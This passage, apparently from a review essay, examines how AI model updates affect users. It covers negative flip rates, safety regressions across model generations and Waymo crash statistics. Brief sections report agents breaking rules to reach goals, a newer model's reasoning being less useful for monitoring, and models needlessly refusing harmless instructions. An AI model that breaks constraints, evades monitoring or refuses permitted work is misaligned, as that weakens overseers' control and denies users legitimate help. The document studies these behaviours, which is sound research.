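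How long a model stays in use also matters. The user loses 60 cents per 100 cases while relearning and gains 28 cents per 100 afterwards. If relearning takes three weeks and use is steady, the user needs about 66 days after an update to make up the loss, slightly longer than the average of 60 days between Opus releases. But a second update of the same kind would put the user well ahead, because the improvements add up while the cost of relearning stays the same. Frequent replacement is worst for users who adjust slowly or get only a small improvement each time.

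### A score and a penalty for new errors

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update fits users' experience with a compatibility score:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both models get right}}{\text{cases that the old model gets right}}.$$

A score of 1 means the update has no negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. In the example above, the score is 77/80, or 0.96. The score counts every flip equally, but users suffer most from flips in cases where they trusted the old model. A developer with many users can't easily find out in which cases each user trusted it.

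The researchers tested how compatible ordinary updates are by training simple models to predict whether a convict would reoffend, a hospital patient would die or a borrower would fail to repay. They trained each old model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. Every replacement was better at telling the two outcomes apart, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means the new model was wrong in 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Some of the old models were barely better than guessing, so many of their right answers were probably luck. Updates to a well-trained model may be more compatible.

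Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D.$$

Here $L$ is the usual training loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. $D$ is the same loss, counted only on examples that the old model got right, and $\lambda_c$ sets its weight. If $\lambda_c$ is 1, those examples count twice as much as the others. The researchers found that a moderate penalty made updates more compatible and reduced performance only slightly, but very high compatibility could mean a large drop in performance. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one, but this worked less well, partly because the new model learned the old one's mistakes.

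*MUSCLE* (2024) applied a similar idea to language models, using an adapter, a small trained add-on. When Phi 2 replaced Phi 1.5, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, rose from 69.8% to 78.0%. With the adapter, it rose to 77.9%, but there were fewer negative flips, which are questions the old model got right and the new one got wrong. Negative flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one, which is a reason to be wary of frequent small upgrades. These tests did not involve users, so they don't measure whether people working with the models made more mistakes.

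### Studies of newer AI systems

Nobody seems to have repeated Bansal and colleagues' experiment with a language model, replacing the model partway through and measuring how often users accept its mistakes. It is unclear whether their result holds for today's AI models, though some recent studies test parts of the argument.

One experiment suggests that old habits can work well on a new model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing instructions for an image generator. They assigned each person to DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3 without saying which. People with DALL-E 3 produced closer copies. The researchers then ran the instructions written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, which gave 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from how people with DALL-E 3 had adapted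 their instructions, mostly through trial and error.

On average, users who kept their old habits would have gained from the switch, whereas Bansal and colleagues' workers did worse after theirs. This may be because people can see at once whether a picture is right, but a worker in the box game had to accept or reject an answer before learning whether it was correct. Someone who asks a language model for a legal precedent is in much the same position. However, nobody in the picture study switched models, so it could not measure how much having to unlearn old habits hinders users.

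In the experiment's third group, GPT-4 rewrote people's instructions before DALL-E 3 received them, which erased 58% of the improvement from the newer model. The users did not know that this might happen, so they could not adapt to it properly.

The argument also concerns how fast people change their minds about an AI system. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) analysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who had AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the estimate did not change.

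This may sound like stubbornness, but often there was little reason to change. The researchers compared the estimates with a standard rule for learning from evidence,

$$p = \frac{S p_0 + c}{S + c + f},$$

where $p_0$ is the user's starting estimate, $S$ is the number of observations it is worth, and $c$ and $f$ are the AI's successes and failures since then. If $p_0$ is 80% and $S$ is 10, one success should raise the estimate to only 81.8%, and many people would round that to 80%. One failure should lower it to 72.7%. Participants were in fact more likely to change their estimate when the outcome was further from what they expected. When they did change it, they moved it about as far as the rule recommends.

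The AI did not change to a new version in this study, and participants always found out whether it had been right. In everyday use people often don't find out, so they probably take longer to notice that a model has changed.

### Habits carried over from a similar system

Relying on an old mental model of an AI system is one form of negative transfer, which psychologists have mostly studied with physical controls. Besnard and Cacitti (2005), in *Interface changes causing accidents. An empirical study of negative transfer*, began with a fatal accident at a steelworks. They suspected that the operator had used a familiar action on equipment that now worked differently, and recreated this in an experiment. Their results supported the idea that a changed interface causes more errors when it doesn't block the old way of working.

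This supports a common reply to worries about replacement, that a clearly different system may cause less confusion than a nearly identical one. A driver who switches to a motorcycle knows that the old habits won't work, but one who switches to a car with the indicator and wiper levers swapped may spend a week turning on the wipers when they mean to signal. Boeing relied on similarity when it expected 737 pilots to treat an MCAS failure on the MAX as a fault they already knew.

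AI products do little to block old habits, since a new model usually appears in the same window and text box and accepts the same instructions. However, the steelworks experiment concerned actions on a device, and judging when to trust an answer may work differently. Nobody appears to have tested whether making a new AI model look or sound different reduces users' mistakes.

Going back and forth between systems causes trouble too. In *Retroactive transfer phenomena in alternating user interfaces*, people learned one keyboard layout and then alternated between it and another. Even small differences in the second layout made them significantly worse at using the whole of the first. People who use different AI models at home and at work might have a similar problem, although they have more time to think than someone who is typing.

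Users can avoid some of these problems by delaying upgrades, but doing so may expose them to security flaws. *The cognitive costs of upgrades*, a review of research on software updates, describes this risk and lists negative transfer among the reasons that upgrades are a burden.

### Pilots in their first year on an advanced aircraft

Airlines retrain pilots before moving them to a new aircraft type, so their experience shows how people adapt when they have help. Flight Safety Foundation's *Transition to Glass* (1999) republished two surveys of pilots who flew aircraft with "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace many of the traditional dials.

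The first survey, a joint project of NASA, Continental Airlines and the University of Miami, followed pilots who were moving to the Boeing 757. Most had never flown an aircraft with a glass cockpit. The researchers questioned 147 volunteers on the first day of training, 102 of them three or four months after training, and 99 of them about a year after they began flying the aircraft.

Most of the pilots thought well of the automation and their training, and were not very anxious about the change. But they worried about losing basic flying skills and having too little time to look out of the window. They were more positive than pilots in earlier studies, and the researchers thought this was partly because cockpit automation had by then been shown to work. In that respect, pilots new to the 757 benefited from other crews' experience with other aircraft.

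When Continental introduced the 757, deliveries were uncertain, and some pilots had to go back to their previous aircraft, or fly another type, before they could start on the new one. The keyboard experiment suggests that this is a bad way to learn a new system. But the questionnaires measured attitudes, not errors, so they can't show whether these pilots made more mistakes, or whether pilots in general made more in their first months. A third of the volunteers had dropped out by the last round, and they may have been less happy with the aircraft than those who stayed.

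The second survey, by Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, covered 1,268 airline pilots in the Asia-Pacific region. A sample that size gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 10 for the 99 pilots at Continental. But the bureau did not follow the same pilots over time. If experienced pilots reported fewer problems in such a survey, the reason could be that they had adapted or that pilots who struggled had moved to other aircraft.

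Opinions of a new technology can change a lot within a few years. Flight Safety Foundation's *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* (1991), by the retired airline captain Harry Orlady, describes two rounds of interviews with pilots of advanced aircraft who had reported safety incidents. In the first round, most said keeping up their manual flying skills was more of a problem than on other aircraft they had flown. In the second, about four years later, four out of five said it was not a problem.

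Orlady thought that new aircraft and new training programmes go through "shakedown periods", in which people find problems and fix them. He found that pilots had little trouble with the differences between aircraft, and that their problems had more to do with their airlines' training and operations. This is encouraging, but about a third of the 92 pilots in the second round worked for one airline, and pilots may not notice their own skills fading. Nearly all of them also wanted more training in the automated systems. Most people who use AI models get no training when the model changes.

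### Silent and announced updates

Users have to notice that something has changed before they can adapt to it. Mohanty, Lim and Luther studied this in *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), using face recognition software that helps people identify the subjects of historical photographs. Online workers used an older model and a more accurate update, and ten people kept diaries while using the models on a real website. The final version of the study (2025) reports that users had difficulty noticing updates, even though the updates affected their behaviour and performance, and that they developed conflicting theories about what the software was doing.

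Users can spot a change in personality more easily than a change in accuracy. People with AI companions felt GPT-5 lacked the humour and spontaneity of GPT-4o, according to *Large Language Lovers* (2026).

In theory, an announcement should help most when a user has a lot of experience with the old model. Suppose a user has seen the old model succeed in 160 of 200 tasks of one kind, and the new model succeeds in 12 of the next 20. A user who doesn't know about the switch and counts all 220 tasks equally will estimate a success rate of 78%. A user who knows about it might count the old record as only 10 tasks and estimate 67%, which is much closer to the new model's observed rate of 60%. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) likewise argues that unexplained updates are most troublesome for users who already know a system well and are confident in it.

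People tend to assume that an update is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people trained a simple game-playing agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava. They corrected its moves in five rounds, and after each round the researchers offered them an updated agent. One group got only a text notice of the update, while the other groups watched the old and new agents play side by side and could reject the new one.

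The researchers warned these groups that an update could make the agent worse. Yet when it did, participants who had watched both agents on the board they had just been correcting chose the better one only 42.0% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Another group, which watched the agents on a board where the agents' scores differed most, chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

People who got only the notice ended up with the worst agents on average, but they also couldn't reject updates. No group received updates without being told, so the study can't show whether a notice is better than none.

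Telling users that a model has been updated is useful if the update fixed the problem, but it can mislead them and do harm if it restores their trust when the problem remains. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, studied ways of repairing trust after an AI system makes mistakes. Solomon and colleagues report that, in that study, simply telling people that the model had been updated could help repair trust.

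People's stated trust in a model may also differ from how much they rely on it. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, found that when an update changed an AI model's explanations, people followed its recommendations as often as before, although their trust in the model and satisfaction with it could change. An experiment on announcements would therefore need to count how many of the model's mistakes people accept, as well as ask whether they trust it.

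Of the three replies to worries about replacement, the claim that users adapt has the most support. The box game showed this directly, and the picture study showed how quickly people can learn what works with a particular model. Experiments with other equipment give some support to the claim that clearly different systems cause less confusion. Announced updates plausibly do less harm than silent ones, but none of these experiments compared the two by counting users' mistakes.

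Side-by-side examples seem more promising than a notice alone, but they would be harder to produce for a language model than for a simple game. Solomon and colleagues could score both agents on every board and pick the most revealing one. An AI developer would have to search a huge range of possible requests to find ones where the new model does worse, and then be willing to show them to customers.

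## Tests that compare successive AI models

Users run into an update's new errors one at a time, but developers mostly publish average scores. Researchers give the old and new models the same questions and count the ones that only the old model answers correctly.

### The negative flip rate

The negative flip rate is the share of questions the old model answered correctly that the new model gets wrong. It equals 1 minus the compatibility score that Bansal and colleagues used.

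Suppose an update raises accuracy from 80% to 85% on a test of 100 questions, with a negative flip rate of 5%. The new model gets 4 of the old model's 80 right answers wrong (5% of 80) and keeps the other 76. To reach 85, it must also correctly answer 9 questions that the old model got wrong. The 5-point gain in average accuracy doesn't show the 4 new errors.

Calculating the flip rate requires the answers to individual questions. Based on the two averages alone, it could be anywhere from 0 to 19%, because the old model could have correctly answered none, some or all of the 15 questions that the new model gets wrong.

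Chance also causes flips. A model that gets each question right 90% of the time will lose about 10% of its right answers if it retakes the same test without an update. Researchers often avoid this by making models always pick the most likely next word. This makes the results repeatable, but an answer that the old model rated only slightly more likely than the alternatives still counts the same as one it rated far more likely.

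### Flip rates of small open-weight models

Sheng and Lu (2026) tested pairs of successive models whose weights anyone can download in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They used two multiple-choice tests (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), two mathematics tests (GSM8K and the harder MATH) and two tests of short programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP). The table gives the negative flip rates for five updates as percentages.

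| Update | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 12.9 |

Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 comparisons and fell by 0.6 points in the other, Llama on MMLU-Pro. The updated Mistral model failed more than half of the 449 MATH problems that the old model had solved, although its accuracy on the test rose by 1.8 points.

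Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. On GPQA, the old models got 28% to 33% of the questions right, and guessing would give 25%. If a model got 30% right by knowing some answers and guessing the rest, about 78% of its right answers would be lucky guesses. A successor that knew the same answers and guessed again on the rest would lose 58% of the old model's right answers. The actual losses were lower, so successive models probably tend to make the same guesses.

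The programming results are imprecise because the tests contain few problems. The updated Mistral model failed 10 of the 43 HumanEval problems that the earlier version had solved, or 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 39%.

All of these models are small, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and were released between December 2023 and April 2025. Only one of them had a reasoning mode, and Sheng and Lu switched it off. A leading model that gets 98% of a test right can have lost at most 2 of the percentage points its predecessor scored, so its flip rate on that test must be low. Flip rates could be much higher on work that leading models still often get wrong, but these tests can't show whether they are.

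### Predicting which answers an update loses

Developers could send a request to the old model, or to a person, if they knew that the new model was likely to get it wrong where the old one would get it right. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs. The simplest is low confidence, meaning the new model assigns a low probability to its own answer. Others compare the two models, for example by measuring how much lower a probability the old model assigns to the new model's answer.

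Each sign's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen lost answer as riskier than a randomly chosen kept one, so guessing would score 50%. The new model's confidence scored 82% to 85% on MMLU-Pro, but between 42% and 80% on HumanEval. Adding a comparison of the two models' probabilities helped most often on the programming tests and MATH, though not reliably. On HumanEval, it raised the score by more than 20 points for the Gemma update and lowered it by 11 for the Mistral update.

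Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the form of the answer explains this. A multiple-choice answer is a single choice, so confidence in that choice would reflect most of the model's uncertainty. A program can look fluent throughout but fail because of one line, which would hardly change the average confidence.

The lost answers also weren't simply the ones that were hardest for the old model. The old model's confidence was a fairly good predictor of which answers would be lost on MMLU-Pro, but on HumanEval this predictor scored between 44% and 64%.

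Prediction is harder in real use because nobody knows which of the old model's answers were right. When Sheng and Lu included all the MMLU-Pro questions, the score for the new model's confidence dropped to about 60%. Low confidence also picks out questions that both models get wrong, where going back to the old model doesn't help.

Going back to the old model can also undo improvements. In the example with 100 questions, sending a random 10% of requests to the old model would on average recover 0.4 right answers and lose 0.9. To break even, a warning sign has to flag lost answers at more than twice the rate it flags newly gained ones.

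Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model clearly helped in one of the three updates tested. The old Gemma model recovered 5 of 17 lost HumanEval answers, which raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three problems. For the Llama update on MBPP, the best sign caught 31% of the lost answers, but overall accuracy did not change. Sheng and Lu chose the signs after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance would probably do worse.

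Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 already send some requests to an older model in fewer than 5% of sessions, so doing this is practical. But those safeguards are meant to prevent misuse, and it is easier for a filter to recognise certain topics than to recognise a wrong answer.

### Relevance judgements by Gemini and GPT models

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (October 2026) covers much newer commercial models, though on a narrow task. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab asked models to grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. They gave every version in a model family the same instructions. One set of instructions, UMBRELA, asks directly for a grade. The other, EXAM, has the model rate how well the passage answers a list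 of questions, then turns those ratings into a grade.

When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced 2.5 Flash, 4.8% of judgements went from right to wrong with UMBRELA and 11.5% with EXAM. Yu and colleagues sometimes describe such figures as shares of the old model's correct judgements, but they must be shares of all judgements. When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, accuracy with UMBRELA fell by at least 20 points, from between 56% and 60% to between 36% and 39%. The paper gives the loss as 28.0%. If that were a share of the correct judgements, accuracy could have fallen by 17 points at most.

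The losses were about 11% and 23% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct judgements. With UMBRELA, GPT-5 mini lost nearly half of its predecessor's correct judgements.

With EXAM, the same switch to GPT-5 mini slightly improved accuracy. UMBRELA reproduces a method that other researchers developed with an early OpenAI model, so it may suit older models better. Rewriting the instructions for GPT-5 mini might recover part of the loss, much as people in the picture experiment got better results from DALL-E 3 by adapting theirs. The flip rates therefore reflect both how the models changed and how well old instructions work on newer models.

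Smaller changes between models seem to turn fewer correct judgements into wrong ones. From Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, released 20 days apart, only 2.3% of all judgements with UMBRELA went from right to wrong, or about 5% of the correct ones. *MUSCLE* had found the opposite tendency, with more of these negative flips when the new model was only slightly better. The difference may depend on whether the developer retrained the model or adjusted an existing one.

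Even the 2.3% could be partly due to chance. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times, and the total number of correct judgements hardly changed, but individual judgements could still have changed between runs. If 200 of 10,000 judgements were as random as coin tosses, the total would typically vary by only about 7, yet rerunning the same model would turn about 50 correct judgements wrong, or 0.5% of all judgements.

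The method also counts a grade of 2 instead of 3 as a complete loss, although the difference might not matter to someone searching the web.

To find out what went wrong, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the old and new models' written reasoning in nearly 12,000 lost judgements. With UMBRELA, the most common fault it identified was that the new model fixated on one aspect of a passage. With EXAM, the most common fault was grading marginal passages too strictly, and in 18% of cases the new model reasoned soundly but gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. The researchers checked only 50 of these diagnoses by hand, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was assessing models from its own family, including itself.

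### Upgrading compared with going back

A user who returns to an old model because they dislike the new one also loses some right answers. With UMBRELA, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 turned 6.7% of all judgements from right to wrong, and moving back did the same to 21.8%.

Yu and colleagues present this as a warning against using older models to save money. It follows directly from the rise in accuracy, however. Every answer that the upgrade gained is an answer that going back loses, so the difference between the two losses must equal the change in accuracy:

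$$21.8 - 6.7 = 15.1 \text{ points}.$$

Going back from the new model in the 100-question example would lose 9 right answers and recover 4.

By the same calculation, the old model can be the better choice. A user who returned from GPT-5 mini to GPT-4o mini for relevance judging with UMBRELA would recover 28 correct judgements in every 100 and lose about 7. A user's tasks may also differ from the test, so someone who mostly asks the kinds of questions that the update made worse could gain by going back even when the average user would not.

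### Safety behaviour in successive versions

Safety tests have less agreement on what counts as an improvement, because a model can become safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models that handle both text and images, then tested their successors on the same 726 requests designed to draw out harmful answers. People rated the answers more than 82,000 times. The share of attempts that succeeded rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 39% to 34% for Alibaba's Qwen models and from 62% to 55% for Mistral's Pixtral models.

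The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often, which probably explains part of their increase. A different group of raters may explain another part, since 17 people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones. But a stricter second group would have pushed all four rates up, so it couldn't easily explain why two rose and two fell. The exact size of the increases is doubtful, because the paper's text gives much lower rates for GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.5 than its table of results does.

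Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found more continuity. They audited 21 open-weight models and concluded that refusal behaviour varies less within model families than between them. On one test, Llama 3 refused 11.1% of harmless requests and Qwen 2.5 refused 0.8%. On another, the refusal rate rose from 6.6% for Llama 2 to 8.6% for Llama 3.1, while the rate of harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. But the comparison across generations covered only Llama and Qwen, and the differences between those two families were not statistically significant ($p$ = 0.07 for refusals and 0.14 for harmful answers).

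Google's models were less consistent. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash needlessly refused 46% of harmless instructions and 2.5 Pro refused 34%, far more than later Gemini models did.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) examined users' complaint that OpenAI's newer models had lost the warmth of GPT-4o. They ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems, five times each, and had an automated system score the answers out of 10. Empathy scores were nearly identical, at 8.7 to 8.8. The score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.4 for GPT-4o to 9.2 for GPT-5-mini, while the score for avoiding risky advice fell from 9.7 to 9.3.

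The crisis scores also became more consistent, as their standard deviation fell from 2.3 to 1.0. This consistency may matter more than the average score, because the harm comes from the conversations in which a model misses the danger. However, GPT-5-mini is a small model and GPT-4o was a flagship, so the two differ in size as well as generation. An automated empathy score also can't show whether people felt understood.

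*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. It compared how often older and newer models in nine product families broke rules while pursuing a goal in the same 40 scenarios. The change could have been due to chance in four families, and rule-breaking increased most clearly in the GPT and Grok families.

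*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) reported harmful-output rates of 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3% for four successive generations of Google's Gemma. Mitra ran the test three times on each generation and did not claim statistical significance.

| Study | Behaviour tested | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | Harmful answers | More in GPT and Claude, fewer in Qwen and Pixtral |
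| Al Hasan and Biswas | Needless refusals and harmful answers | Small within Llama and Qwen |
| Keeman and Keeman | Replies to people in distress | Better at recognising crises, worse at avoiding risky advice, equal empathy |
| *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* | Rule-breaking by agents | Less in five families, more in four |
| Mitra | Harmful outputs | Highest in the third of four Gemma generations, lowest in the fourth |

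Across the studies, newer models were not reliably safer than older ones. There is also some evidence that developers carry their general approach to safety from one model to the next. In both generations tested by Ford and colleagues, Claude had the lowest rate of harmful answers, followed by GPT, Qwen and Pixtral, though the gap between Claude and Pixtral shrank from 53 points to 36.

The tests conflict on how steady refusal rates are. Al Hasan and Biswas found little change within model families, but the newer GPT, Claude and Gemini models refused noticeably less than their predecessors. The two families in their audit may be steadier than the commercial ones. A family can also look steady when compared with a very different one. Llama's refusal rate, for example, rose by 30% of its original value and still counted as stable.

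The two studies of OpenAI's models are more compatible than their headlines suggest. A model that refuses less and offers more help has more chances to give harmful answers or risky advice, but it could also be quicker to respond when someone is in danger.

### Training methods that limit regressions

Work on preventing negative flips began with image classifiers. Sheng and Lu trace it to Yan and colleagues, who proposed a training method for such models in 2021. Xie and colleagues applied the idea to language later that year. As *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) explains, they wrote the update as a problem with a limit:

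$$\text{minimise } L \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{negative flip rate} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $L$ is the new model's usual training loss and $\varepsilon$ is the highest flip rate that the developer will accept. Training can't easily enforce this limit directly. An answer either flips or it doesn't, so a small change to the weights usually leaves the flip rate exactly where it was and gives the training process no direction to follow. They therefore replaced the limit with a penalty that grows smoothly as the new model's predictions move away from the old one's. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

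With distillation, the new model can also learn the old one's mistakes, which is the drawback that Bansal and colleagues noticed. Another early method combined several new models into an ensemble. Averaging their predictions cancels some of the chance effects of any single training run, but the developer has to run several models to answer each request. In 2023 Lai and colleagues proposed combining the old and new models' predictions, and *MUSCLE* introduced its small trained adapter in 2024.

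More recent work protects the old model's margins. A classifier's margin is the gap between its scores for the right answer and the next best one. If an image of a cat scores 5 for "cat" and 2 for "fox", a small change in the weights won't alter the answer, but it might if the scores are 5 and 4.9. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), by Ricci and colleagues, trains a classifier to keep its old margins while it learns new categories. This reduces negative flips among the old categories but may leave the model worse at recognising the new ones.

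*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* deals with models that learn to say when they can't answer a question about an image. Such training can make a model decline questions it used to get right. The paper's method adds the option of declining without changing the model's answers. It sets the threshold for declining using images kept out of training, so that the model loses no more than a chosen share of its correct answers.

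A developer can also check a limit on flips by testing. If a new model correctly answers all 300 questions in a random sample of those the old model got right, then by the $3/n$ rule its flip rate on questions of that kind is below 1%, with 95% confidence. Covering enough kinds of questions is harder, because a general-purpose model handles far more kinds than a classifier does, and a training penalty can protect only the examples that the developer thought to include.

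### What developers report about their new models

With each major model, leading developers publish a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and risks. Recent cards from Anthropic report setbacks. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes them as similar to earlier models overall, but with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely corrected these by changing the system prompt in its own app. Companies that build on the models with their own system prompts may not get that correction.

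In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls the results mixed compared with Mythos 5. The new model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. Anthropic again found that the safety instructions in its app's system prompt helped. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on harmful and harmless requests, though its replies in longer conversations tended to be too long and detailed.

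The best example of a new version that starts out safer is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that it handled difficult harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. In OpenAI's tests, refusals of forbidden cybersecurity requests rose from 59% to 91.5%.

eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's finding that Astra's written reasoning is substantially less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. A developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour could therefore miss more of it, even if the model misbehaves less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

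Developers choose these tests themselves and have an interest in good results, so the setbacks they admit are more convincing than the gains they report. Overall rates also don't show how many individual results changed between models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of a set of requests and Astra refused 91.5% of the same set, so Astra could have answered anywhere from none to 14% of the requests that GPT-5.6 Sol refused.

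Some weaknesses persist from one model to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2, "like previous models", shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in research, such as overestimating how new an idea is. A flip rate would not count these failures, because the old model had them too.

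## Field records of driverless cars and released AI models

Developers' own tests can't show whether an AI system has a new-type accident hump once it is in use. Finding out requires a count of failures and a measure of exposure, and records of driverless cars come closest to providing both. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities and publishes its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) notes that few other operators do.

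### Waymo's injury crashes per mile

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 it estimates human drivers would have had on the same streets. It counts every crash in which anyone was reportedly hurt, inside or outside its cars and regardless of fault.

Operators must report these crashes to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records and mileage in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises that rate because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes.

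Without that last step, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%. Waymo's injury rate is also lower because some of its cars are empty, so nobody inside them can get hurt. In Jang's sample of the more serious crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 44% when the car had a passenger. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be 72%. With both changes, it would be about 59%.

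Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar result by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, they read descriptions of crashes up to the end of 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer in which someone was injured.

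### Crash rates by period

Waymo combines driverless miles across all its software releases and vehicle generations. But it updates its totals every few months, so subtracting each total from the next gives a rate for each period. The first row of the table comes from *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, with the reduction as Jang gives it. The other rows are calculated from Waymo's totals for 127.2 million, 170.7 million and 271.3 million miles. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) dates the 127.2-million-mile total to September 2025.

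| Period | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Per million miles | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To October 2023 | 7.1 | 3 | 0.41 | 80% |
| November 2023 to September 2025 | 120.0 | 91 | 0.76 | 81% |
| October to December 2025 | 43.6 | 28 | 0.64 | 83% |
| January to June 2026 | 92.0 | 54 | 0.59 | 82% |

The last row leaves out Atlanta, because Waymo added all of its miles there to the total at once.

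The table shows no early rise in Waymo's crash rate. The rate has fallen since 2025, but the human rate for the same streets fell by about as much, from roughly 4 to 3.3 per million miles, probably because Waymo was expanding into areas with fewer crashes. The safety of Waymo's cars relative to human drivers has stayed about the same throughout.

The early data are too sparse to rule out a modest hump. Three crashes in 7.1 million miles give a 95% interval of 0.09 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, so the true early rate could have been almost twice today's. Victor, Kusano and colleagues found no reported injuries in the first million miles in *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, but a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers could also have had none with a little luck.

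Teoh and colleagues' yearly figures contain one hint of a hump. Waymo's rate of injury crashes serious enough to report fell from 0.66 per million miles in 2023 to 0.20 in 2024, and it fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco. These rates come from only six crashes in 2023 and eight in 2024. If the true rate had not changed, at least six of the fourteen crashes would still have happened in 2023 about 3% of the time by chance. Waymo's broader count of injuries doesn't show the same fall, so the evidence for a hump is weak.

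Even a large hump in the first 7.1 million miles would barely change the overall reduction, because those miles are less than 3% of the total. If the rate over those miles had been seven times the overall rate, as the accident rate was in the early years of Boeing variants, the overall reduction would be 79% instead of 82%.

Injury crashes are also an imprecise measure of faults in Waymo's software, because new software can do little about a driver who runs into the back of a stopped car. Nearly half of the injury crashes (88 of about 183) were front-to-rear collisions. In Teoh and colleagues' smaller sample of two-vehicle front-to-rear collisions, another driver hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another vehicle twice.

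Companies can also get through much of a hump before they remove the human driver, since safety drivers can take over when the software makes a mistake. The companies with the worst early records may not last long enough to build up a long record. Uber's test programme ended after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise, a General Motors company, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Judging driverless cars by Waymo alone leaves out companies like these.

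### The RAND calculation

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they take far more driving to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the $3/n$ bound, 95% confidence requires

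$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

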